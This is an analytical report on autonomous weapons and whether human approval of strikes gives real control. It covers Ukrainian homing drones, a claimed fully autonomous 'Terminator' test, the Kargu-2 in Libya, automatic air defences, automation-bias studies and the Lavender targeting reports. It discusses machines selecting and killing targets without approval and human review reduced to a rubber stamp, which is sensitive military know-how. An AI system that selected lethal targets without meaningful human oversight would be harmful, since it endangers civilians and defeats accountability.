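Autonomy in Ukraine's drones is most commonly used to steer towards a target that a person has chosen. Kyiv Independent describes how this works in first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a bunker, a missile launcher or a soldier. The software keeps that object in view and steers towards it, even if Russian jamming then cuts the link. Unlike a Phalanx operator, the pilot chooses the target but may be unable to stop the attack.

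One company sells the vision module for roughly $70, and the technique has spread quickly. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range FPV drones got it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a report that the software takes over for the last several hundred metres of the flight.

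The Russian Lancet-3 does not always hit the target it has locked onto. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Although a human had presumably approved the vehicle as a target, the weapon hit something no one had approved.

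Ukraine's official position is that a human decides on every strike. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* largely supports this, finding that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in the National Guard likewise said that what exists is "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and guidance in the final approach.

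In some accounts, it is harder to tell whether a person approves each strike. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a drone operator says he can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and the system will home in once it has the target in view. Its software recognises types of vehicle, including cars, trucks and motorcycles. An operator who has already picked out one truck has approved that strike, but one who sends the drone to a stretch of road and lets the software pick the truck has approved an area and a type of target, much as a Harpy's crew does. The same hardware could be used either way. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that the software on Ukraine's long-range drones also identifies military equipment in the final phase, which raises a similar question.

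In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that a Ukrainian military unit had tested fully autonomous attack drones about two years earlier. According to his account in *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026), a Crooks and Liars repost of a New Scientist report, the unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew three to five kilometres in around ten minutes and then entered a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them without a communications link or video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, adding that it was a single test and that nobody had used the method more widely.

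The evidence for this is thin. According to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), Kokhanovskyy was not present and no recording of the attacks exists. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found several dead soldiers and a truck, and it concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where something else could have killed the soldiers. The defence ministry did not answer questions about the test, and official confirmation is unlikely, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he had some reason to impress a journalist, although he was describing something his government forbids.

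According to РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, his new company is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that take off by themselves when they detect an attacking drone, but an operator has to give the final command. Two people would run all 64. If this works as planned, Ukraine will require human approval to destroy an unmanned drone, although a ship's crew lets its Phalanx fire without approval.

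These reports and the July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia by a Russian drone, apparently without a radio link, suggest that attacks without human approval have happened in this war but are not yet routine. Activists told the Associated Press in November, in the report that WFTV carried, that drones that can strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely.

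### What happened in Libya

For several years the best-known example of an autonomous weapon hunting people was the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. The example rests on one paragraph in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. According to the Panel, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back those of Khalifa Haftar in 2020. Armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

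People later read claims into this paragraph that it does not contain. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone carried out any particular attack. Even if a weapon didn't need a data link, its operators may have used one, and "remotely engaged" describes an attack by a human pilot at least as well as an autonomous one. The Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually, as KPBS (2021) reported. The Panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out. It mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but apparently meant losses of Haftar's air defence systems.

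Even the date is uncertain. Al-Monitor places the likely use in March 2020, but the paragraph gives no date for the attacks on retreating troops, and the Panel listed 27 May as the date it identified the weapon's transfer to Libya. Some sources for this part of the report are confidential military ones that outsiders can't check. STM denied that the Kargu-2 can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The company knows its product best, but a company criticized for selling killer robots would be likely to deny that capability.

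The UN Panel of Experts on Libya established that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, and it believed that autonomous weapons attacked retreating forces there. It did not establish that a machine chose to kill a person. The Harpy is a better example of a weapon that attacks without approval of each strike. The Panel also listed the Harpy among the arms that reached Libya in 2020, but it attracted far less attention.

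### Which weapons pass which definitions?

The table applies the standards for human control to the four main kinds of weapon. The verdicts are this report's inferences from each standard, and they assume that trained crews use the weapons as intended.

| Standard | Phalanx, automatic mode | Patriot or Aegis, automatic mode | Harpy | Drone that homes in after a pilot picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
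| Human approval of each strike | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| ICRAC | Fails, no time to deliberate | Fails, no time to deliberate | Fails, nobody assesses the particular radar | Passes only while the link lasts |
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | Passes if a short defence counts as one attack | Doubtful in busy airspace | Doubtful if the area is large or the search long | Passes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes if the crew knows the system's weaknesses | Passes if planners know enough about the area | Passes |
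| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes while only real threats fit the criteria | Failed in 2003 | Fails if it would attack a radar on a school roof | Passes unless it swerves to another object |
| ICRC | Passes away from civilians | Passes against missiles, doubtful near airliners | Passes only within tight limits on area and time | Passes, since a person chose the target |
| Department of Defense | Allowed, normally without senior review | Allowed, normally without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed without senior review |
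| Bode and Watts | Doubtful, little time to question the system | Failed in the disasters they studied | Fails, nobody can question its choice | Passes at the choice of target, but aborting needs a link |

The standards differ most on the Harpy. Horowitz and Scharre, the ICRC and the Pentagon could all accept its use in the right place, but ICRAC could not, nor could anyone who holds that a human must approve each strike. For the ICRC and Article 36, the answer depends on the mission. They might accept a Harpy that searches a stretch of desert for twenty minutes but would probably reject one that searches a city for several hours.

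The drone does best on these standards, although it may be beyond anyone's control in its last seconds and its target may be a soldier on foot. Phalanx does worse on several of them, even though a person can stop it at any time and it mostly shoots at missiles. The ranking comes out this way because most of the standards depend more on who chose the target than on who could still intervene. Someone who judged the weapons by whether a person can abort the attack would rank Phalanx above the drone.

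### What these weapons prove about the approval claim

Some lethal systems, including Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy, can attack without a human approving each strike. According to Small Wars Journal, a human keeps authority over the final decision to engage under current US concepts. That may be true of AI that recommends targets, but it isn't true of a ship's gun like Phalanx in automatic mode.

By SIPRI's count, at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. This shows what their armed forces accept, but armed forces can be wrong about whether a human should approve each strike. Armies on both sides used poison gas in the First World War, and states later banned it.

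After reviewing all of these weapons, SIPRI's researchers expected that most would seem unproblematic "to the large majority of states and civil society experts". This was an informed guess, not a poll. If it was right, few specialists believe that a human must approve every strike without exception, because that rule would require ships to switch off their automatic guns.

Defenders of the claim that a human must approve each strike can answer that most of these weapons are defensive, aim at objects and work within narrow bounds, so exempting them would barely weaken the claim. This answer works very well for a Phalanx that shoots down a missile over open sea. Even Asaro was willing to discuss exempting missile defences.

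It works badly for the Harpy. Users send it into enemy territory to destroy air defences, which is an attack in the ordinary sense. Its list of targets is narrow, but it can search for a long time and over a wide area, and the Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours. It aims at radars rather than people, but radars often have crews. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile raises the same problem. An operator can assign it an area in which to search for armoured vehicles, and although it can reportedly tell them from buses and cars, they also carry people.

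Even purely defensive weapons can endanger crewed aircraft. In 2003, Patriots protecting troops shot down two aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles, killing three people. A weapon may be "defensive" because of why its crew switched it on and "aimed at objects" because of what its software looks for, but its target can still have people aboard.

A narrower claim fits these cases better: a human must make the decision whenever a weapon targets people, while other rules cover vehicles, ships and radars. Buyers of sentry guns, which detect people by their heat and movement, seem to have wanted something like this. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to carry out every step itself, including warning the person it had detected. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password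 and give the order to fire. By 2017, DODAAM said, every customer used that mode.

The ICRC treats attacks on tanks and on infantry differently, though both kill people, because a soldier on foot may surrender before the strike. That is a reason to check again before attacking a person, and it doesn't imply that the tank crew's lives are worth less. The "Terminator" test, if it happened as described, broke even this narrower rule. Ukraine forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, but HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that, according to Kokhanovskyy, the government has been discussing with arms companies whether to relax its rules.

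## Whether human approval gives real control

Buyers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun preferred to have an operator give the order to fire. This safeguard works only when the operator can recognise a bad target in the time available and is willing to refuse. The same is true of any requirement for human approval, whether it covers every strike or only attacks on people.

Doubts about whether human approval gives real control make expert opinion harder to count. A specialist may believe that humans must control weapons but conclude that operators mostly approve whatever the machine proposes. She might then reject "a human in the loop" as the rule and prefer tight limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire. She would still support human control, so it would be wrong to count her as an opponent of it.

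### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, they act on the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a target the machine has mislabelled. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

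In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others without one. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring the instruments. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The students were not pilots or soldiers, and the task did not involve choosing targets.

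*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) used a military task but again no soldiers. Its 9,000 participants were adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds, an aid recommended an answer after participants had given their own, which they could then keep or change. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still under test, and whether its advice was right.

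Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds where they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the aid's influence, not how often it misled people. The participants also did poorly at the task, averaging 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. Horowitz and Kahn's own follow-up suggests that the public would do the task differently from the people who would do it in a real military, although they had seen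 no reason to expect a difference.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The margins of error are wide, about 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the civilians, but they don't overlap.

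Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the aid had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. The "tested" aid was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding only to a label, although an officer who approves strikes ought to care whether a system has been tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and infer that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because it seems to include cadets who agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their table contains 516 cadet rounds. Counting every easier round with AI advice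 would give about 519 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice). This problem can't easily explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they probably had more correct first answers to abandon.

It is less clear that military training made the difference. The cadets were all American and took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues consider the two groups comparable but accept that they can't prove training was the cause.

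### What a picture of an aircraft leaves out

Participants in both studies gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who reviews an AI's list of targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one, which probably makes it harder to disagree.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time. Armed forces are unlikely to field a system that inaccurate, but a better one might make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate how often a reviewer would approve a wrong target.

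Other features of laboratory studies could exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used specialists doing tasks close to their real work. Soldiers who know that a mistake will kill someone may also take more care than volunteers looking at pictures.

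Soldiers in combat may be exhausted, frightened or under orders to hurry, and no survey has recreated those conditions. The pictures shown to participants had a correct answer, friend or enemy, whereas an officer may have to decide whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, and whether the likely civilian harm is excessive. Participants also did not work in a chain of command. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's own procedures could tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case an unbiased soldier who followed them would make the same errors as a biased one.

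### When the machine sees better than the person

Approval can add very little even when the operator is careful and unbiased. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once someone knows what the machine recommended:

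Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether the weapon attacks, and Y is the machine's label, "target" or "not a target". H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. If the operator always follows the machine's recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the human share is zero. The share is 100 per cent if the label doesn't help predict what the operator will do.

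Suppose a weapon's sensors find 1,000 objects, 200 of which are real targets. Given equal numbers of targets and other objects, the machine alone would sort about 93 per cent correctly, and the operator alone about 69 per cent. In Douer and Meyer's example, a wrong attack counts as two thirds as bad as a missed target for both. By their equations, the machine would label about 203 objects as targets, 27 of them wrongly. The operator, who must approve each attack, would veto one or two of the 203 and prevent about one of the 27 mistakes. The human share is about 2 per cent.

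When operators know how good the machine is, they are right to doubt a blurred impression that contradicts it, and doing so isn't lazy. Douer and Meyer calculate that the human share in determining the outcome falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and warn that operators may take the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

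The score measures how much influence an operator has, not how good their judgement is. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. A low score can mean that the machine is doing well, so someone who cares only about accuracy may see nothing wrong with it. It is a bigger problem for those who want human approval because they believe, on moral grounds, that a person should really decide.

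In the same calculation, approval matters a good deal when the operator demands much stronger or much weaker evidence before attacking than the machine does. If their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten, the human share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent, even with a machine three times as sensitive. An officer who worries far more about killing civilians than the designers did would therefore stop many attacks that the machine recommends.

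Douer and Meyer get the same score for a human in the loop, who must approve an attack, and a human on the loop, who can veto one, because both can allow or stop the attack and the model ignores time. In combat the difference could be large. If the operator freezes or is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval won't fire, but one that only a veto can stop will. That is a good reason to prefer approval, at least for attacks on people, and it holds even if the operator is no better a judge than the machine.

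The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that the operator is perfectly rational, knows exactly how accurate the machine is, and has a separate source of information, such as a camera image when the machine uses radar. Many reviewers would not meet all these conditions. For example, an officer who sees only what the system displays has no independent information that could contradict it.

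### The airliner that a crew chose to shoot down

The crew of the USS Vincennes themselves decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, so their decision would have met a requirement for human approval of each strike.

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of harm from too little trust in a machine. They say the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis system's correct identification. "Rejected" may be too strong, because the crew still had to interpret the system's data, and they could have misread or overlooked it under pressure without distrusting the system.

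The Patriot crew in Kuwait that destroyed a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake and believed a wrong label. Trusting the computer less would have helped them, but it is poor general advice for people who approve strikes, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust theirs more. Neither case shows how often human review fails.

### Twenty seconds per target

More recently, the Israeli military used software called Lavender in Gaza to flag suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender is not a weapon, and officers authorised the strikes, so a human was in the loop. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, that this approval often meant little. His sources said that early in the war the army let officers adopt the software's lists without thoroughly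 checking why it had flagged someone or examining the raw intelligence.

Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes one of the sources as saying that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. He did this for dozens of targets a day.

If his account is accurate, the short time was only part of the problem, because the officers also assumed that women on the list were there by mistake and men were not. A post for the Lieber Institute gives the system's reported error rate as 10 per cent. Checking whether a target was male would catch the wrongly listed women but miss every wrongly listed man, however long the officer took.

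The evidence comes from people whom outsiders can't question. +972 Magazine later attributed the findings to six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Abraham identifies only by initials, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their account. The passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces attributes both the 20 seconds and the phrase "rubber stamp" to a single source. +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not a separate confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

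The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that some of the claims about its use of Lavender were "baseless in fact", and denied using AI to identify terrorists (AI Incident Database, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target.

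A military spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve each target, according to UPI (2024). Israeli academics whose views appear in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also maintain that legal advisers and senior officers review the machine's proposals afterwards.

The IDF's reply and the investigation conflict less than they seem to. The IDF described what its rules require, while the officer described what he did, and people break rules in wartime. The IDF didn't say how long reviews took. The officer described one stage of the process, and others may have reviewed the same target later. But a second approval helps only if the second person checks something new. If a commander approves a name because an analyst already has, the target may have had only one 20-second check.

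In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues judge that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". But the officer was describing how long he chose to spend, not a 20-second limit. Kahn and colleagues also think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the most important human decision came before any individual review, when someone decided how sure the military had to be that a person was a militant. An analyst who then applied that standard conscientiously would still have approved many doubtful targets.

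In their Lieber Institute post, Mako and Al-Thani go too far in the other direction and attribute the 20 seconds to operators in general. Their broader argument doesn't depend on this. They think a flexible standard like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" may work in a short engagement, when an operator can concentrate, but can quickly become nominal when a system produces thousands of targets. A strict rule that a human must approve every strike could also become nominal, because a tired analyst can comply by clicking "yes" all day.

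### What better review would take

Human checks do catch errors. In the West Point experiment, cadets who received wrong advice in the easier rounds kept their first answer more than 90% of the time. Judging by their practice scores, most of those answers were probably right. An army that removed such reviewers would lose those corrections.

The design of the system also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Adding an explanation is less reliable, because one that is too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An analyst could instead see the intelligence first and the machine's label only after reaching a view, an option that the aircraft experiments suggest but did not test.

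By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI that asks states to reduce automation bias by training the people who use or approve such systems. The May 2025 draft in the Geneva talks called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Mako and Al-Thani want minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

Independent review of each target takes time, and saving time is a major reason armed forces buy these systems. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Reviewing 300 proposed targets for ten minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish the list in an hour and 40 minutes. Experts who doubt that armies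 will allow the 50 hours have a reason to rely on limits that commanders set in advance. Those who think law or training could make armies allow that time can still defend human approval as the rule.

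## What a survey of expert consensus would have to measure

A specialist who distrusts human approval but wants strict limits on where a weapon may fire could count as a supporter or an opponent of keeping humans in the loop, depending on the survey's questions. Polls of the public show how much wording can matter. Researchers have tried many more wordings on the public than on specialists, so these polls are a useful guide to the mistakes an expert survey could make. They are not evidence of what experts think, because most respondents know little about weapons or the law of war, and wording may sway specialists less.

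### How wording moves the public's answers

The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries about autonomous weapons in 2017, 2018 and 2020, the last two for the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Its 2018 question described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with today's drones, and asked how people felt about using them in war. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. Opposition had been 56 per cent in 2017, though Human Rights Watch (2019) notes that the earlier poll left out Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands. When Ipsos asked the question again in 2020, with the same wording but in 28 countries, 62 per cent were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch.

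Adding one clause to a survey question can change the answers a great deal. In August 2018 researchers at Brookings asked 2,000 US internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes, 39 per cent said no and the rest were unsure. When the question added that adversaries were already developing them, 45 per cent said yes and 25 per cent said no. Neither result is comparable with Ipsos's 61 per cent, because "AI for warfare" could include software that schedules supply trucks.

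In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, as she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva. Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, built on her survey with an experiment, published in 2016, that tested the effect of context. When he asked a similar question without context, 48 per cent were opposed and 38 per cent in favour. Support was higher among people who first read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that public opposition is "contextual".

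Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had tested only the weapons' possible advantages. Nobody in his experiment read about malfunctions or dead civilians, which might have increased opposition. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and he agreed that scenarios with less effective weapons were worth testing. His experiment shows that opinion changes, but not what people would think after hearing both sides. An expert survey should therefore include scenarios in which machines do worse than people as well as ones in which they do better.

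Accuracy seems to matter a great deal. In the *Algorithmic Aversion?* experiment, 999 US citizens chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Preferences shifted quickly towards the autonomous drone when participants read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. The experiment found no evidence that naming an officer who would be responsible for civilian deaths reduced opposition. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues later tested people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

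*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in early 2026. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes, and three involved lethal force. Within each set, the AI's role ranged from supporting a decision to acting by itself. In every country, the lowest rating went to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

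Even so, only the United Kingdom's average rating for that system, 3.89, fell below 4, the middle of the scale. The United States average was 4.31. Yet American respondents also agreed, with an average of 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, a view that, taken literally, should have led them to give the defence system a 1.

The two answers may be less contradictory than they look. "Defence" suggests protection, "enemy units" may have made people think of tanks, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound principled. But a poll that asked only one of the questions would have found either overwhelming agreement with the principle or lukewarm acceptance of the system. People also found the principle easier to judge. In the United Kingdom, 934 of 1,000 respondents gave an opinion on it, but only 767 rated the defence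 system.

Jungherr and colleagues combined the statement with two similar ones to measure principled opposition to lethal autonomy. This measure was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses. It predicted lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system, but much less strongly than people's general view of AI's benefits predicted higher ones. A specialist's agreement with a principle may likewise poorly predict which weapons she would accept.

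The study's design is useful, but its six items differ in more than lethality and automation. Someone may prefer finding evacuation routes to jamming enemy communications for reasons unrelated to either. The item that Jungherr and colleagues class as lethal and "human-in-the-loop" describes AI that suggests attack options, without mentioning whether a person must approve the attack. To isolate the effect of approval, a survey would have to keep everything else in the description the same.

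### Whom to ask

An expert survey would need to sample at least five groups, because no single profession has all the relevant expertise. The groups are machine-learning researchers, engineers who build or test weapons, lawyers who specialise in armed conflict, military officers with experience of using weapons, and ethicists of war. For each group, the organisers would need a sampling frame, a list from which to draw names at random.

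Zhang and colleagues drew their machine-learning researchers from people who had published at two leading conferences. This method is clear and repeatable, but they acknowledged that it might miss industry researchers who work on products. For lawyers, the survey's organisers could combine people who publish in journals on the law of armed conflict with serving military legal advisers. War colleges have convenient lists of officers, but a better list would cover officers who have served in air defence, artillery or drone units. Armed forces and weapons manufacturers would have to cooperate, and they might refuse or try to choose who answers.

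The organisers of a survey would have to decide whether to count only people who have written about autonomous weapons as experts. This group would include the people who know the arguments best, but it would probably over-represent people who wrote because the weapons worried them. A wider sample avoids this problem but includes lawyers who have never thought about loitering munitions. The organisers could sample from the wider field, ask everyone how much they have worked on the subject, and check whether the most knowledgeable people answer differently.

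A survey should report each profession's results separately. Suppose 90 per cent of 1,000 machine-learning researchers agree with a statement, but only 50 of 100 military lawyers do. The combined figure is 86 per cent, which hides the even split among the lawyers. If the statement is about what the law requires, the lawyers' split is the more important result.

Even a difference between professions may partly reflect age. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* reports that 41 per cent of US respondents under 35 supported using the weapons, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. If the researchers surveyed were mostly young and the officers mostly middle-aged, age could explain part of any gap between them.

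An unqualified claim about "experts" also covers those in China, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey. Some of them could not safely contradict their governments, even in a survey that promised anonymity. Organisers who can't get honest answers there should limit their claim to the countries where they can. Translation needs care too, since the French *contrôle*, for example, can mean checking something as well as commanding it. Jungherr and colleagues had a second group of linguists review their translations.

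### Separating morality, law, effectiveness and policy

A respondent who agrees that "a human must approve each strike" may be making a moral judgement, interpreting the law, predicting what works or recommending a treaty. A survey can separate these by asking four questions about the same weapon, one for each meaning.

| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Morality | Would it be wrong to let this weapon attack without a person approving the strike, even if it made fewer mistakes than a trained crew? |
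| Present law | Does international humanitarian law, as it stands, require a person to approve this strike? |
| Effectiveness | Would requiring approval here lead to more civilian deaths, fewer, or about the same number? |
| Policy | Should states adopt a binding rule that requires a person to approve strikes like this one? |

A respondent can consistently answer no to the legal question and yes to the policy question, because people usually propose new rules when they think the old ones are inadequate. Another might find the attack morally wrong but oppose a treaty because rivals would cheat. A fifth question could ask who should be held responsible for the deaths if the weapon hits the wrong target, so that people who hold only the responsibility claim can express it.

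Every respondent should see a plain description of what the weapon does and what the people around it do. The main questions should avoid terms such as "killer robot", "meaningful" and "in the loop", because definitions of human control differ widely. The organisers could still measure the effect of the slogan "a human must stay in the loop" by asking a random half of respondents to judge it and the other half to judge "the weapon must not attack until a person has approved that attack". If the slogan got much more support, some people who endorsed it evidently had something weaker than approval in mind.

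Respondents also need a way to give reasons and admit doubt. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 18 per cent of people chose "not sure". When she asked them to explain in their own words, many expressed serious reservations and a preference for caution. Horowitz warned that people with unformed opinions may answer open questions differently each time, and that many people find moral views hard to put into words. A survey could ask for an explanation before offering a list of reasons, and two people could then classify the written answers without knowing the respondent's profession.

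Horowitz also pointed out that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views about autonomy with views about weapons. A pacifist engineer would reject both an autonomous drone and a piloted one. The list of reasons should therefore include opposition to force in general, and respondents should rate weapons that people control directly as well as autonomous ones.

The survey should ask respondents to rate their confidence in each answer. An officer may be 95 per cent sure how long a crew needs to check a radar track and only 55 per cent sure what Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires. Offering "outside my expertise" as an answer would keep respondents from guessing out of politeness.

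### Scenarios that vary one feature at a time

Direct questions still leave respondents to imagine the weapon, and one may picture a ship's gun while another pictures a drone hunting soldiers. Researchers can prevent this by using short scenarios whose features vary at random, as Paul Lushenko did in a conjoint experiment with US officers. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) applied the same method to the American public's views of military strikes. Expected civilian casualties affected support most, and effectiveness mattered too, but respondents also relied heavily on the type of weapon.

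For autonomous weapons, five features seem essential:

- the target: an incoming missile, an armoured vehicle or a person on foot;
- the setting: open sea, empty desert or a city;
- the time available for a decision: five seconds, two minutes or an hour;
- the machine's accuracy: more mistakes than a trained crew, as many, or half as many;
- the human role: approving each strike, watching with the power to stop it, or only setting limits beforehand.

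These make 243 combinations, though the organisers would drop those that make no sense, such as a soldier on foot on the open sea. If 246 people in a profession each rated eight scenarios, the survey would produce 1,968 ratings for that profession. That is about eight per combination, far too few to compare single scenarios. But each version of a feature would appear in roughly 656 ratings, so researchers could estimate how much it matters on average whether, say, the target is a vehicle or a person.

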